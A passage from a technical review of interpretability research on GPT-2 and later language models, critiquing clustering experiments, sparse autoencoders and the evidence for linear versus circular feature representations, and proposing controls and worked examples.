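Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters can be meaningless too, as Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016). In one example, 500 random points from a single Gaussian formed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2. Rerunning the algorithm isn't a sufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some plots stay extremely stable while fitting noise.

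A better check is to compute, for each full activation, the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same label, then repeat this with shuffled labels. Even a real difference between neighbourhoods may not carry over to other models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, by correlating their distances between the same texts. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only 0.10 over the closest neighbours. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation tends to shrink when the distances are all similar.

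### Letters, sums and languages

Jorgensen's first experiment used prompts such as "Repeat the string 'x y f'. x y", where x and y could be any letters. All the GPT-2 models correctly continued this prompt with "f". Other versions of the prompt had different answers. In the early layers of GPT-2 large, the last token's activations formed 26 clusters, one for each letter the prompt could end in. In deeper layers these clusters separated by answer, until there was one large group per answer, each still made up of 26 small clusters. The activations then reflected both the current token and the next one.

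The early clusters are unsurprising, since each activation starts from the embedding of its own token. The later grouping is more interesting, but it might reflect which letters the prompt contains, because the answer also appears there. Prompts such as "Repeat the string 'f x y'. f x" would test this, because they contain an "f" but have a different answer.

Jorgensen next tested arithmetic in GPT-2 small, comparing sums of integers from 0 to 24 with products, shuffled sums, "sums" of random tokens, strings of random tokens and the openings of ordinary sentences. The singular values fell fastest for sums and products, whose curves were almost identical, and slowest for random strings and ordinary text. GPT-2 is bad at arithmetic, so getting the answers right can't explain why the curves for sums and products are so similar.

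Jorgensen suggested that the model might represent integer addition itself, because sums of random tokens varied more than sums of integers. But small integers are already more similar to each other than random tokens are. A fairer comparison would join 25 colours or first names with plus signs. A second control would list pairs of integers without a plus sign, to test whether the addition matters.

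The t-SNE plots separated sums from products, but every sum contains "+" and every product contains "*", so the operator token alone could explain the separation. Some shuffled sums were mixed in with the ordinary ones at layers 1 and 4 but were separate from them by layer 7. Jorgensen takes this to suggest that early layers might not distinguish "2 + 2 =" from "+ 2 2 =". If the plots show only last-token activations, the shuffled sums near the ordinary ones may instead be those that still ended in "=". Using only shuffles that keep the "=" at the end would show which explanation is right.

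Sentences in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese also formed mostly separate groups in GPT-2 small, though the three Romance languages largely merged after the final layer. Counting how often each token appears in a sentence would probably separate the languages too. A stricter test would compare activations for the same token in different languages, such as "de", which is common in French, Spanish and Portuguese.

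Jorgensen couldn't explain why the language groups looked like strands rather than round clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues found that pinched or one-dimensional shapes often appear when t-SNE is stopped too early. If the sentences differed in length, GPT-2's position vectors might also have stretched the groups. Running t-SNE for longer and colouring the points by sentence length would help tell these explanations apart.

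### Questions about a family

In the best-controlled experiment, GPT-2 XL completed prompts about a fictional family. Each prompt introduced a painter, his wife, their two children and the wife's brother, then ended with an unfinished sentence about the name of one of the wife's relatives. Each character could have any of ten names. In one of Jorgensen's three datasets the correct answer was always Taylor, in another the relation was always "brother", and in the third both were fixed. The analysis used only the final token, "is", so every difference had to come from the earlier text.

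After the first layer, the t-SNE clusters corresponded to the wife's name. Jorgensen suggests that this is because her name appears most often. It is also the final name in the prompt, which could explain the clusters equally well. Near the end of the network, prompts that shared a relation clustered by answer, and those that shared an answer clustered by relation, even though the relation is no longer useful once the model has found the name.

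When both were fixed, Jorgensen found clusters that followed the name of a cousin, although the question was always about the brother. Weaker GPT-3 models sometimes gave the cousin's name by mistake, and larger ones ranked it second, so the clusters may reflect a common error. However, the template printed in the thesis doesn't mention a cousin, so either the actual prompts were different or the label is wrong. Jorgensen also arrived at this explanation after inspecting the clusters, so it needs a test on new prompts, with the grouping predicted in advance.

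Reconstruction gave similar results. When the target was the doubly fixed dataset, the fixed-relation prompts scored higher in early layers and the fixed-answer prompts scored higher in later ones. The offset can't easily explain the switch, because both datasets share it at each layer. But the fixed-relation prompts all end in "brother is", so the early similarity may come from the neighbouring word. Replacing "brother" with "sibling" in half the prompts would show how much of the similarity depends on that word.

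Newer models also group prompts by answer. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the clusters in the full activation space. In Qwen3-8B, the silhouette score for prompts grouped by correct answer letter rose from 0.02 at layer 23 to 0.27 at layer 24. Agreement between the answer letters and k-means clusters rose from 0.16 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In Mistral-7B, the silhouette score reached only 0.10.

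Coskun and colleagues also made the activations more evenly spread at the layer where the clusters appear. The clusters became less distinct and accuracy fell. This suggests that the model uses the clusters, although the change may also have damaged other information.

### Genres and tasks

To study less regular text, Jorgensen had GPT-3.5 write eight-line fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. In GPT-2 small, the stories' activations clustered by genre from the middle layers onwards.

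A serious weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, so the hundreds of fantasy stories may be very similar to one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected repeated answers to the same prompts from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt. It would be better to use stories by many human writers, and to test the pattern on different writers from those used to find it.

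Vocabulary could also explain the clusters, since fantasy stories use words like "dragon" more often than sports stories do. Running the same analysis on the text alone would test this. If word counts separate the genres as well as GPT-2's activations do, the clusters show only that the activations reflect vocabulary. When *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) ran this kind of analysis on ordinary text embeddings, the principal components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary rather than style. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from a newer model, Mistral-7B. It found that simple linear classifiers could identify genre from the model better than they could solve a control task, and that deeper layers gave better results, but it used only two datasets.

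Jorgensen then added to the end of each story a question about its genre, a question about how likely it was to happen, or a request to continue it, and ran the resulting texts through GPT-2 XL. The target for reconstruction was fantasy stories with the request to continue. Science-fiction and sports stories with the same request scored higher than fantasy stories with the genre question, so Jorgensen concluded that the task affects the activations more than the genre does.

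This comparison between task and genre favours task, though, because prompts with the same task end in the same words, while stories of the same genre share only a subject, which comes earlier in the prompt. Using several wordings of each request would make the comparison fairer.

In early layers, fantasy stories without an added question were less similar to the target than fantasy stories with the genre question, but from about layer 35 they were more similar. Both sets with questions end in "A:", which could explain the early result. The later result could arise because a bare story and a request to continue are both naturally followed by more story.

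### Rewording a question

The last experiment used only fantasy stories and varied the wording of the genre question. The target was "What is the genre of this story? Answer in one word". A second version changed the word order, a third read "The genre of this story is:", and a fourth left out the instruction to answer in one word. Jorgensen compared these with the likelihood and continuation questions, using a single component for the reconstruction.

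In GPT-2 small, the reordered question matched the target well at every layer, but the third version matched it less well than the two questions about something else did. In GPT-2 XL's final layer, all the genre questions matched the target better than those two did. Jorgensen presents this as limited evidence that larger models are better at recognising the same task in different words.

The likelihood question gives this some support, because it also contains "Answer in one word" and shares more of its ending with the target than the third version does, yet it matched less well in XL. But the model prepares its next token in the final layer, and the genre questions all call for the same token, so XL may have grouped the questions by their answer rather than their meaning. The third version is also the only one that doesn't end in "A:". Jorgensen didn't subtract the offset either, so the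 two models' scores depend partly on its size.

Reconstruction has another flaw here, which is that it ignores sign. An activation that points in exactly the opposite direction to the leading component gets a perfect score. A corrected version of the experiment could use a cosine instead:

1. Collect fantasy stories by many human authors and cut them to the same number of tokens.
2. Write eight wordings each of the genre question and the likelihood question, all of equal length and with the same last five tokens.
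3. Write eight more questions that have nothing to do with the story but have the answer "fantasy", such as one asking for the second word in the name of the *Final Fantasy* games.
4. Check that the model usually gives the right answers, then store the last token's activation at every layer.
5. Using half the stories and half the wordings of each question, compute the average activation for each kind of question. Let $m$ be the mean of these three averages, and let $v$ be the genre average minus $m$.
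6. Using the other stories and wordings, compute the average cosine between $x-m$ and $v$ for each kind of question.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with shuffled question labels, and again with word counts in place of activations.

If the model represents the meaning of the question, new wordings of the genre question should score clearly higher than unrelated questions with the same answer. If both score about the same, the next token is enough to explain the scores. Running this test on GPT-2 small and XL would fairly test the difference between them, provided both can answer the questions.

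Research on newer models partly supports the effect of size. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that larger Gemma models separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences more clearly, because their representations of unrelated sentences were less similar to each other. Their representations of paraphrases were also slightly less similar, whereas Jorgensen's explanation would suggest that they become more similar with size.

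In all seven experiments, Jorgensen also chose properties that seemed likely to matter, and acknowledges testing only a handful. It would be useful to test properties that should make no difference, such as whether a story has an even number of words. If those also produced clusters, the method would be finding structure too easily.

### Variation relative to the model's prediction

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used more systematic prompt sets to study 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, none of them GPT-2. The most constrained set has 14 questions, each in 16 versions with the same meaning and the same one-token answer. The versions combine four two-way choices: the phrasing of the question, the phrasing of the answer constraint, whether irrelevant text comes first, and the output format instruction.

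Guda splits the last token's activation $h$ into four parts at right angles:

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F$$

The part $h_P$ lies along the prediction direction, the row of the output matrix $W_U$ for the token the model predicts. Guda removes this part and finds the leading principal components of what remains across all prompts, which give $h_D$. The leading components of what remains after $h_D$ is also removed give $h_S$, and the rest is $h_F$. The participation ratio determines how many components go into $h_D$ and $h_S$.

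In the ten instruction-tuned models, $h_D$ had about 4 effective dimensions and $h_S$ about 10.5. Adding one for the prediction direction gives a total of fewer than 20, although the activations have between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates. This total didn't grow with the width of the model. $h_F$ had another 33 to 65 effective dimensions.

The prompt set probably explains much of the low number. If the effects of the question and of the four choices added up, the 14 questions could account for at most 13 dimensions and the four choices for at most 4, for a total of 17 in a model of any width. On 96 varied story openings, the effective dimension of $h_D$ alone rose to 13.6 on average. Guda likewise concludes that the number depends on how much the prompts require the model to distinguish, not on the model's width.

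It is also unclear how much the prediction direction contributes. On the constrained prompts, it was on average at about 84 degrees to the main directions of variation, so removing it should barely change them. $h_D$ and $h_S$ may therefore be close to ordinary principal components. Guda compared the split with one ordered only by variance, which showed a weaker contrast in how tightly the parts cluster locally. But the two splits also divided the components differently, which may account for the weaker contrast. A direct test would replace the prediction direction with another token's direction or a random one, which Guda acknowledges nobody has tried.

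Guda's most surprising result was that in $h_F$, prompts from the same group were usually less similar than prompts from different groups. Part of this could be an artifact of the arithmetic. Suppose $h_D$ and $h_S$ contained everything that distinguishes one question's average from the overall average. Then, after removing a component common to all prompts, the 16 leftover vectors for each question would sum to zero. Vectors that sum to zero point away from one another on average, so versions of the same question would look less alike than versions of different questions. Applying the same split to artificial vectors with similar groups would show how much of the effect still appears.

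The study also gives some evidence that size alone doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording. Among eight models without instruction tuning, Guda reports that $h_D$ was sensitive to paraphrasing only in Gemma 27B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 72B, two of which are large. After instruction tuning, paraphrasing had almost no effect on $h_D$ in any of the eight.

To see whether these parts affect what the models write, Guda scrambled the directions within each part during generation. Scrambling $h_D$ changed the next token for 64 per cent of prompts and often changed the kind of response, for example from continuing an argument to commenting on it. Scrambling $h_S$ usually left the opening intact and changed what came later. The directions that distinguish these prompts therefore affect the output. However, $h_D$ varies more than $h_S$, so scrambling it may change the output sooner simply because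 it moves the activation further. Repeating the test with changes of equal length would check whether this explains the difference in timing.

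## Testing whether a concept is a direction, a loop or a subspace

Comparing groups of texts can show that GPT-2's activations depend on a property such as language or task, but not what form the property takes inside an activation. The property could be a single direction, where a stronger property means a larger multiple of one fixed vector. Its values could also form a loop in a plane, or occupy a larger subspace that few other properties share. The form matters for control because adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line rather than around a loop.

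### Two versions of the claim

Most work on this question starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a linear function of the activation is enough to read off a feature. For some vector $w$ and number $b$, the value $w\cdot x+b$ is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. The strong form is about what activations consist of:

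$$x = m + \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $m$ is the offset, each $f_i$ is a fixed direction for one feature, and only a few of the strengths $a_i$ are above zero for a given token. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) accept that activations are sums of a few features, but argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features do not lie along a line.

The weak form, which requires only that a linear readout can detect the concept, is easy to satisfy. Suppose the seven weekdays sit at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1. Projecting onto Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. A linear readout can therefore work perfectly even when the concept is a loop. It can also fit pure noise, because in 768 dimensions a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labelling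 of almost any 769 points, so only its accuracy on new activations counts as evidence.

The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the activation. If $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$, reading along $f_1$ also picks up 0.6 of $f_2$. Reading along $(1,-0.75)$ gives 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for $f_2$, but this vector is 37 degrees away from $f_1$.

### What the architecture favours

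The argument for directions is strongest for attention. Once a head has computed its attention weights, its output is a linear function of the normalised activations. If the normalised activation at one token contains $2f$, then whatever else it contains, the head adds $2a\,W_{OV}f$ to the current token, where $a$ is the attention weight. The head therefore maps the direction $f$ at one token to the direction $W_{OV}f$ at another. Queries, keys and the final token scores are also linear projections of normalised activations.

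An MLP starts with projections too. Each neuron computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. But $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so a neuron's response to two features together needn't equal the sum of its responses to each. An MLP can also bend a straight line of activations. Suppose a quantity $t$ lies along one direction, and three neurons switch on at $t=0$, 1 and 2, each adding a vector at right angles to the others'. As $t$ grows, the activation's path turns each time another neuron switches on. With thousands of neurons, the path could look like a smooth curve.

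The architecture therefore makes directions easy to copy and read, but it does not especially favor one-dimensional representations over two-dimensional ones, because a layer can read both coordinates of a loop with two projections.

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tried to rebuild the input weights of each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small as a plain sum of token embeddings and attention outputs. In the first layer, the sum reached a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real weights for over 80 per cent of neurons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there are 50,257 token embeddings to choose from. For a random target in 768 dimensions, the sum of the 40 best matches among 50,257 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.62 with the target.

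The word lists are better evidence. One neuron's list includes "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", a grouping that random matching would be unlikely to produce. Knittel and colleagues also switched off a later-layer neuron that seemed to promote the word "to". The score for "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

If features are directions, the simplest arrangement would give each one its own neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, checked how many neurons recur when GPT-2 is retrained from different random starting points. For each neuron in one model, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of four others over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation that randomly rotated neurons would give. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3 per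 cent), compared with 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M. The recurring neurons usually had clear meanings, such as medical text or a comma just before the current token. The models may still have learned the same features, because each feature could be spread over several neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles. Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly. The smallest useful case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

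$$f_1=(1,0),\quad f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Any two of the feature directions have a dot product of −0.5. We can read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Active features and strengths | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
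| $f_1$ at 1, $f_2$ at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. Two equally strong features are each recovered at half strength, a weak feature is lost when a strong one is also active, and three equally strong features cancel completely. This interference is less common when features are rarer. If each feature is independently active 1 per cent of the time, more than one is active in only about 1 per cent of the cases where any are. If each is active 30 per cent of the time, that share rises to a third.

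More dimensions reduce interference between features but don't eliminate it. If 50 features with random directions and strength 1 are active at once in GPT-2 small, the dot product of the activation with an inactive feature's direction is typically about $\sqrt{50/768}$, or 0.26. Out of about 24,500 inactive features, about 600 would look active at more than half strength. A model that relies on superposition therefore needs to arrange its directions better than at random, for example by letting directions overlap only when their features never occur together.

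### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. It computes a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, or dictionary entries, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb the offset. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss:

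$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries used to rebuild it. Training normally fixes every entry's length at 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the entries to match, without making $z$ any sparser.

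The penalty also distorts the strengths. If one feature is active with true strength $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. Every strength is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than that is set to zero. Newer versions avoid the problem by keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths (TopK) or learning a threshold for each entry (JumpReLU).

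Joseph Bloom trained a widely used set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one for each layer, with 24,576 entries each. On average, a token activates about 12 entries at the first layer and 50 to 70 from the middle layers onwards. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing such dictionaries, has a page for each entry. Entry 8113 at layer 2 is automatically labelled "terms related to architectural or organizational structures". It is active on 0.016 per cent of tokens, or roughly 500 of the 3.1 million tokens used for the page.

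This entry most raises the scores of the tokens " structure" (1.14), " structures" (0.97), " stru" (0.94), " arrang" (0.90) and " Structure" (0.89), though these needn't be the tokens that activate it. It also raises the score of "xual" by 0.81 and lowers that of "yah" by 0.86. Values of that size can evidently arise without any clear meaning, so only the top few tokens are informative.

An entry can have a sensible label even if the model doesn't use it. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* tested whether the model uses such entries by removing chains of related ones across several layers. One chain seemed to represent being inside parentheses. Removing it while the model processed a prompt about the Lisp programming language lowered the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42 per cent to almost zero, while removing an arbitrary chain of the same length lowered it by only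 3 percentage points. A chain for acronyms passed a similar test. But removing an arbitrary chain lowered the probability of the top prediction just as much as removing a chain that seemed to represent words starting with C. Keeping only the chosen entries wrecked the output, so none of the chains was enough by itself.

### How much the dictionaries miss

Bloom's dictionaries leave about 1 per cent of the variance unexplained at the first layer and up to 9 per cent at later layers. When 9 per cent is unexplained, the typical error is about 30 per cent as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the rebuilt ones raises its loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by up to about a quarter. An error's effect on the loss depends on its direction as well as its length.

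Extreme tokens can inflate explained variance. In the earlier example, where one token in a thousand was extreme, a dictionary that rebuilt only the extreme tokens would explain 69 per cent of the variance but capture no structure in ordinary text.

An autoencoder can also explain much of the variance with the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Recovering features is probably harder in this test than in GPT-2, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere much more than 50 in 768. But when all the features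 were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none, so interference can't fully explain the poor recovery.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their entries, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders; 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few entries; and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others. In one of the random versions, though, entries could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so training could still determine up to 36 per cent of an entry's squared length.

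The tests may not be sensitive enough to show the difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures sometimes ranked worse autoencoders above better ones, either on a synthetic model or during training. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoders three times each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction. The best test that didn't measure reconstruction used 113 datasets instead of the usual 5.

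As of 2026, a dictionary is a good source of candidate features for GPT-2, but each candidate needs its own causal test. A high benchmark score isn't enough to show that the model computes with the dictionary's entries.

### Features that don't reduce to directions

Any plane contains two directions, so finding a feature in a plane doesn't refute the strong form. Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is really two simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it is one of these:

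- Two independent features. For place names, latitude and longitude might vary independently, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- A mixture of features that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A ring is neither of these. If its first coordinate is at the maximum, the second must be zero, and this dependence survives any rotation. To measure independence, Engels and colleagues rotate the plane, estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and take the minimum. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one coordinate tells you about the other. To detect mixtures, they look for a thin band that contains as many points as possible:

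$$M_\epsilon=\max_{v,c}\;P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a perfectly even ring would score about 0.22. GPT-2's weekday feature scored 0.475, with a minimum mutual information of 0.95 bits. The weekday feature is therefore not close to an ideal ring, but it is less reducible than most other candidates.

Engels and colleagues took their candidates from Bloom's dictionaries. They grouped entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. The three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. For weekdays and months, the first principal component was overall strength, which also sets the ring's radius,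 so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The days and months are very unlikely to fall in calendar order around their rings by luck. Seven items can go around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring direction, and twelve items in about 20 million. But a ring follows if the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week. The principal components of such a pattern are waves, and plotting a cosine wave against a sine wave draws a circle. Years can produce arcs and loops for much the same reason, even though 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. The rings show that GPT-2 represents neighbouring days as similar, but not that it calculates with angles. It could learn the similarity from neighbouring days appearing in similar sentences.

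Engels and colleagues tested that with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got 8 of 49 weekday questions right and 10 of 144 month questions, about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B scored 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B scored 29 and 143, so the causal tests used these two models:

1. Collect activations at the weekday or month token and keep their five leading principal components.
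2. Fit a linear map from these components to evenly spaced points on a circle.
3. In a new run, move the activation to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside that plane to its average over all the prompts.
4. Measure how the scores of the old and new answers change.

In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest alone. The plane from the Mistral dictionary also worked, although it wasn't fitted to these questions. It carried over to a neighbouring layer better than a plane that was fitted to them.

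When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They take this as evidence that the model treats the circle as a two-dimensional representation. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't establish that later layers do any circular computation. Seven linear readouts, one per weekday, would produce the same wedge-shaped regions. At radius $r$ and angle $\theta$, the readout for a weekday at angle $\theta_k$ would give a score proportional to $r\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$, so which score is largest depends only on the angle.

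It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and suspected that their grouping method might have missed some. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of grouping the entries for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Grouping entries by which ones were active together separated the three concepts well, but grouping them by similar direction failed to. Entries for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions, so the search in GPT-2 may have missed some loops by splitting them into pieces.

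### Searching for subspaces by neighbour distance

The entries of a dictionary have to be combined to reveal a loop or a subspace. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, search for the subspaces directly. They expect features that exclude one another to share dimensions, such as the previous token being "the" and the previous token being "under". They expect features that often occur together to be at right angles, because otherwise they would interfere with one another.

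We can extend the earlier example of three overlapping features in a plane by adding a vertical dimension with two more features, one pointing up and one down. We assume every activation contains one feature from the plane and one from the vertical dimension. If we project the activations onto the original plane, they lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If we project them onto a plane that mixes the two groups of features, they spread over an area, and their neighbours are further away. We can therefore find the right division by choosing the one that brings neighbours as close together as possible.

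Huang and Hahn rotate the activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$, divide the new coordinates into $S$ blocks, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{dist}\big(\hat{h}^{(s)}_n,\hat{h}^{(s)}_{n^*}\big),\qquad \hat{h}_n=Rh_n$$

Here $h_n$ is an activation, $\hat{h}^{(s)}_n$ is its part in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that block. A rotation can't shrink the whole cloud of activations, so it can only make neighbours closer by finding structure. During training, the method also merges any two blocks that have high mutual information. In an artificial test with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the method almost perfectly recovered the two groups that Huang and Hahn built in.

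For GPT-2 small, they used the two-name task and the task of completing a range of years so that the second year is later. Other researchers had already traced how the model does both. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from a different prompt, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

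| Information changed | Neighbour distance | Grouped dictionary entries | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject's name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject's name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Both methods clearly beat random subspaces, but on these figures they are almost tied, averaging 0.69 and 0.68. Neighbour distance does better when the effects are divided by each subspace's size or variance. With those versions included, it averages 0.71, against 0.56 for grouped dictionary entries. The adjustment is reasonable, because a large subspace can have a large effect just because it contains more. However, Huang and Hahn report the settings that did best on these same five tests, which probably makes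 their method look better than it is.

The subspaces often have recognisable roles. For one occurrence of the token "a" at layer 4, separate subspaces held the token itself, the preceding word "under", its position in the text, and the topic of licences. Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as which Nobel Prize Max Planck won. One subspace mainly affected whether the model gave the fact it had learned in training, and another affected whether it copied the false answer from the prompt.

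The method starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a two-dimensional ring of weekdays. It looks for something closer to a variable, such as "the previous word", whose values might be directions, clusters or loops.

### Telling straight parts from curved ones

Bhalla and colleagues propose describing an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, which can be curves, surfaces or straight rays. This description covers both directions and loops, and it reduces to the strong form if all the manifolds are rays. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Autoencoders covered each curve with many overlapping entries. For years, some entries were active for a particular final digit and others for a particular decade. Two autoencoders could divide the same curve differently and both be right, which may explain why retraining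 an autoencoder often gives different entries.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) offers a way to separate the straight and curved parts of an activation by projecting it onto the tangent space, which contains the directions in which one can move from a point while staying on the manifold. Suppose an activation is the sum of $3c$, where $c$ is a feature direction, and a point on a circle of radius 2 around zero. Strengthening the feature moves the activation along $c$, so $3c$ lies in the tangent space. Movement around the circle is at right angles to the line from zero to the point, so the projection removes the circular part and keeps $3c$.

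This worked almost perfectly in a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained both to add modulo 53 and to copy a short list of numbers. The network used circles for addition and straight directions for copying. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the copying and reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the rest had the opposite effect.

They then tested Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, but not GPT-2. They used a linear approximation of the later layers to read off which tokens an activation was promoting, and compared the results for its tangent and curved parts. In Qwen, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the full activation on all six sets of prompts. On arithmetic, however, removing the curved part made the results worse in OLMo and LLaMA, and in OLMo the curved part alone did better than the full activation. This suggests that most of what such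 a readout can detect is direction-like, with arithmetic as the main exception.

The offset in GPT-2's activations hardly varies from text to text, so much of it would lie outside the tangent space and the test would count it as curvature. Mackey and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where zero is. The weekday feature might cause the opposite error. If its strength varies, its points form a cone, and scaling a point moves it along the cone's surface. The vector from zero to the point then lies in the tangent space, so the test would classify the ring as straight.

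### Which description fits

A curved arrangement doesn't oblige the model to use the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The numbers lay on a curve, but changing the activation along a single direction was enough to change the answer. An attention head copied the first number to the second number's position, where the two representations added up:

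$$v_1 f_1(y_1)+v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ were nearly perpendicular, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ turned each number into a position along its direction. MLP neurons then compared the numbers within small regions of the plane spanned by the two directions, and later neurons combined the results. Attention behaved as the architectural argument predicts, and the MLPs did the nonlinear computation.

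Which part of the structure matters probably depends on the task. Comparing two numbers requires only their order, which a line preserves. Counting forward from Saturday requires Sunday to be next to Monday, and the seven pairs of neighbouring days can't all be equally close on a line. The same concept might therefore act as a direction in one calculation and a loop in another.

The claim that every feature is a direction is too strong, because experiments on Mistral and Llama changed the models' answers about weekdays by moving a two-dimensional feature. Directions still describe many yes-or-no features well, and the GPT-2 results don't require a curve to represent whether text is inside parentheses. For ages, dates and other ordered concepts, the evidence favours treating directions as local approximations. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 outside the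 circle, while a step as long as the arc from one weekday to the next ends 0.34 outside it.

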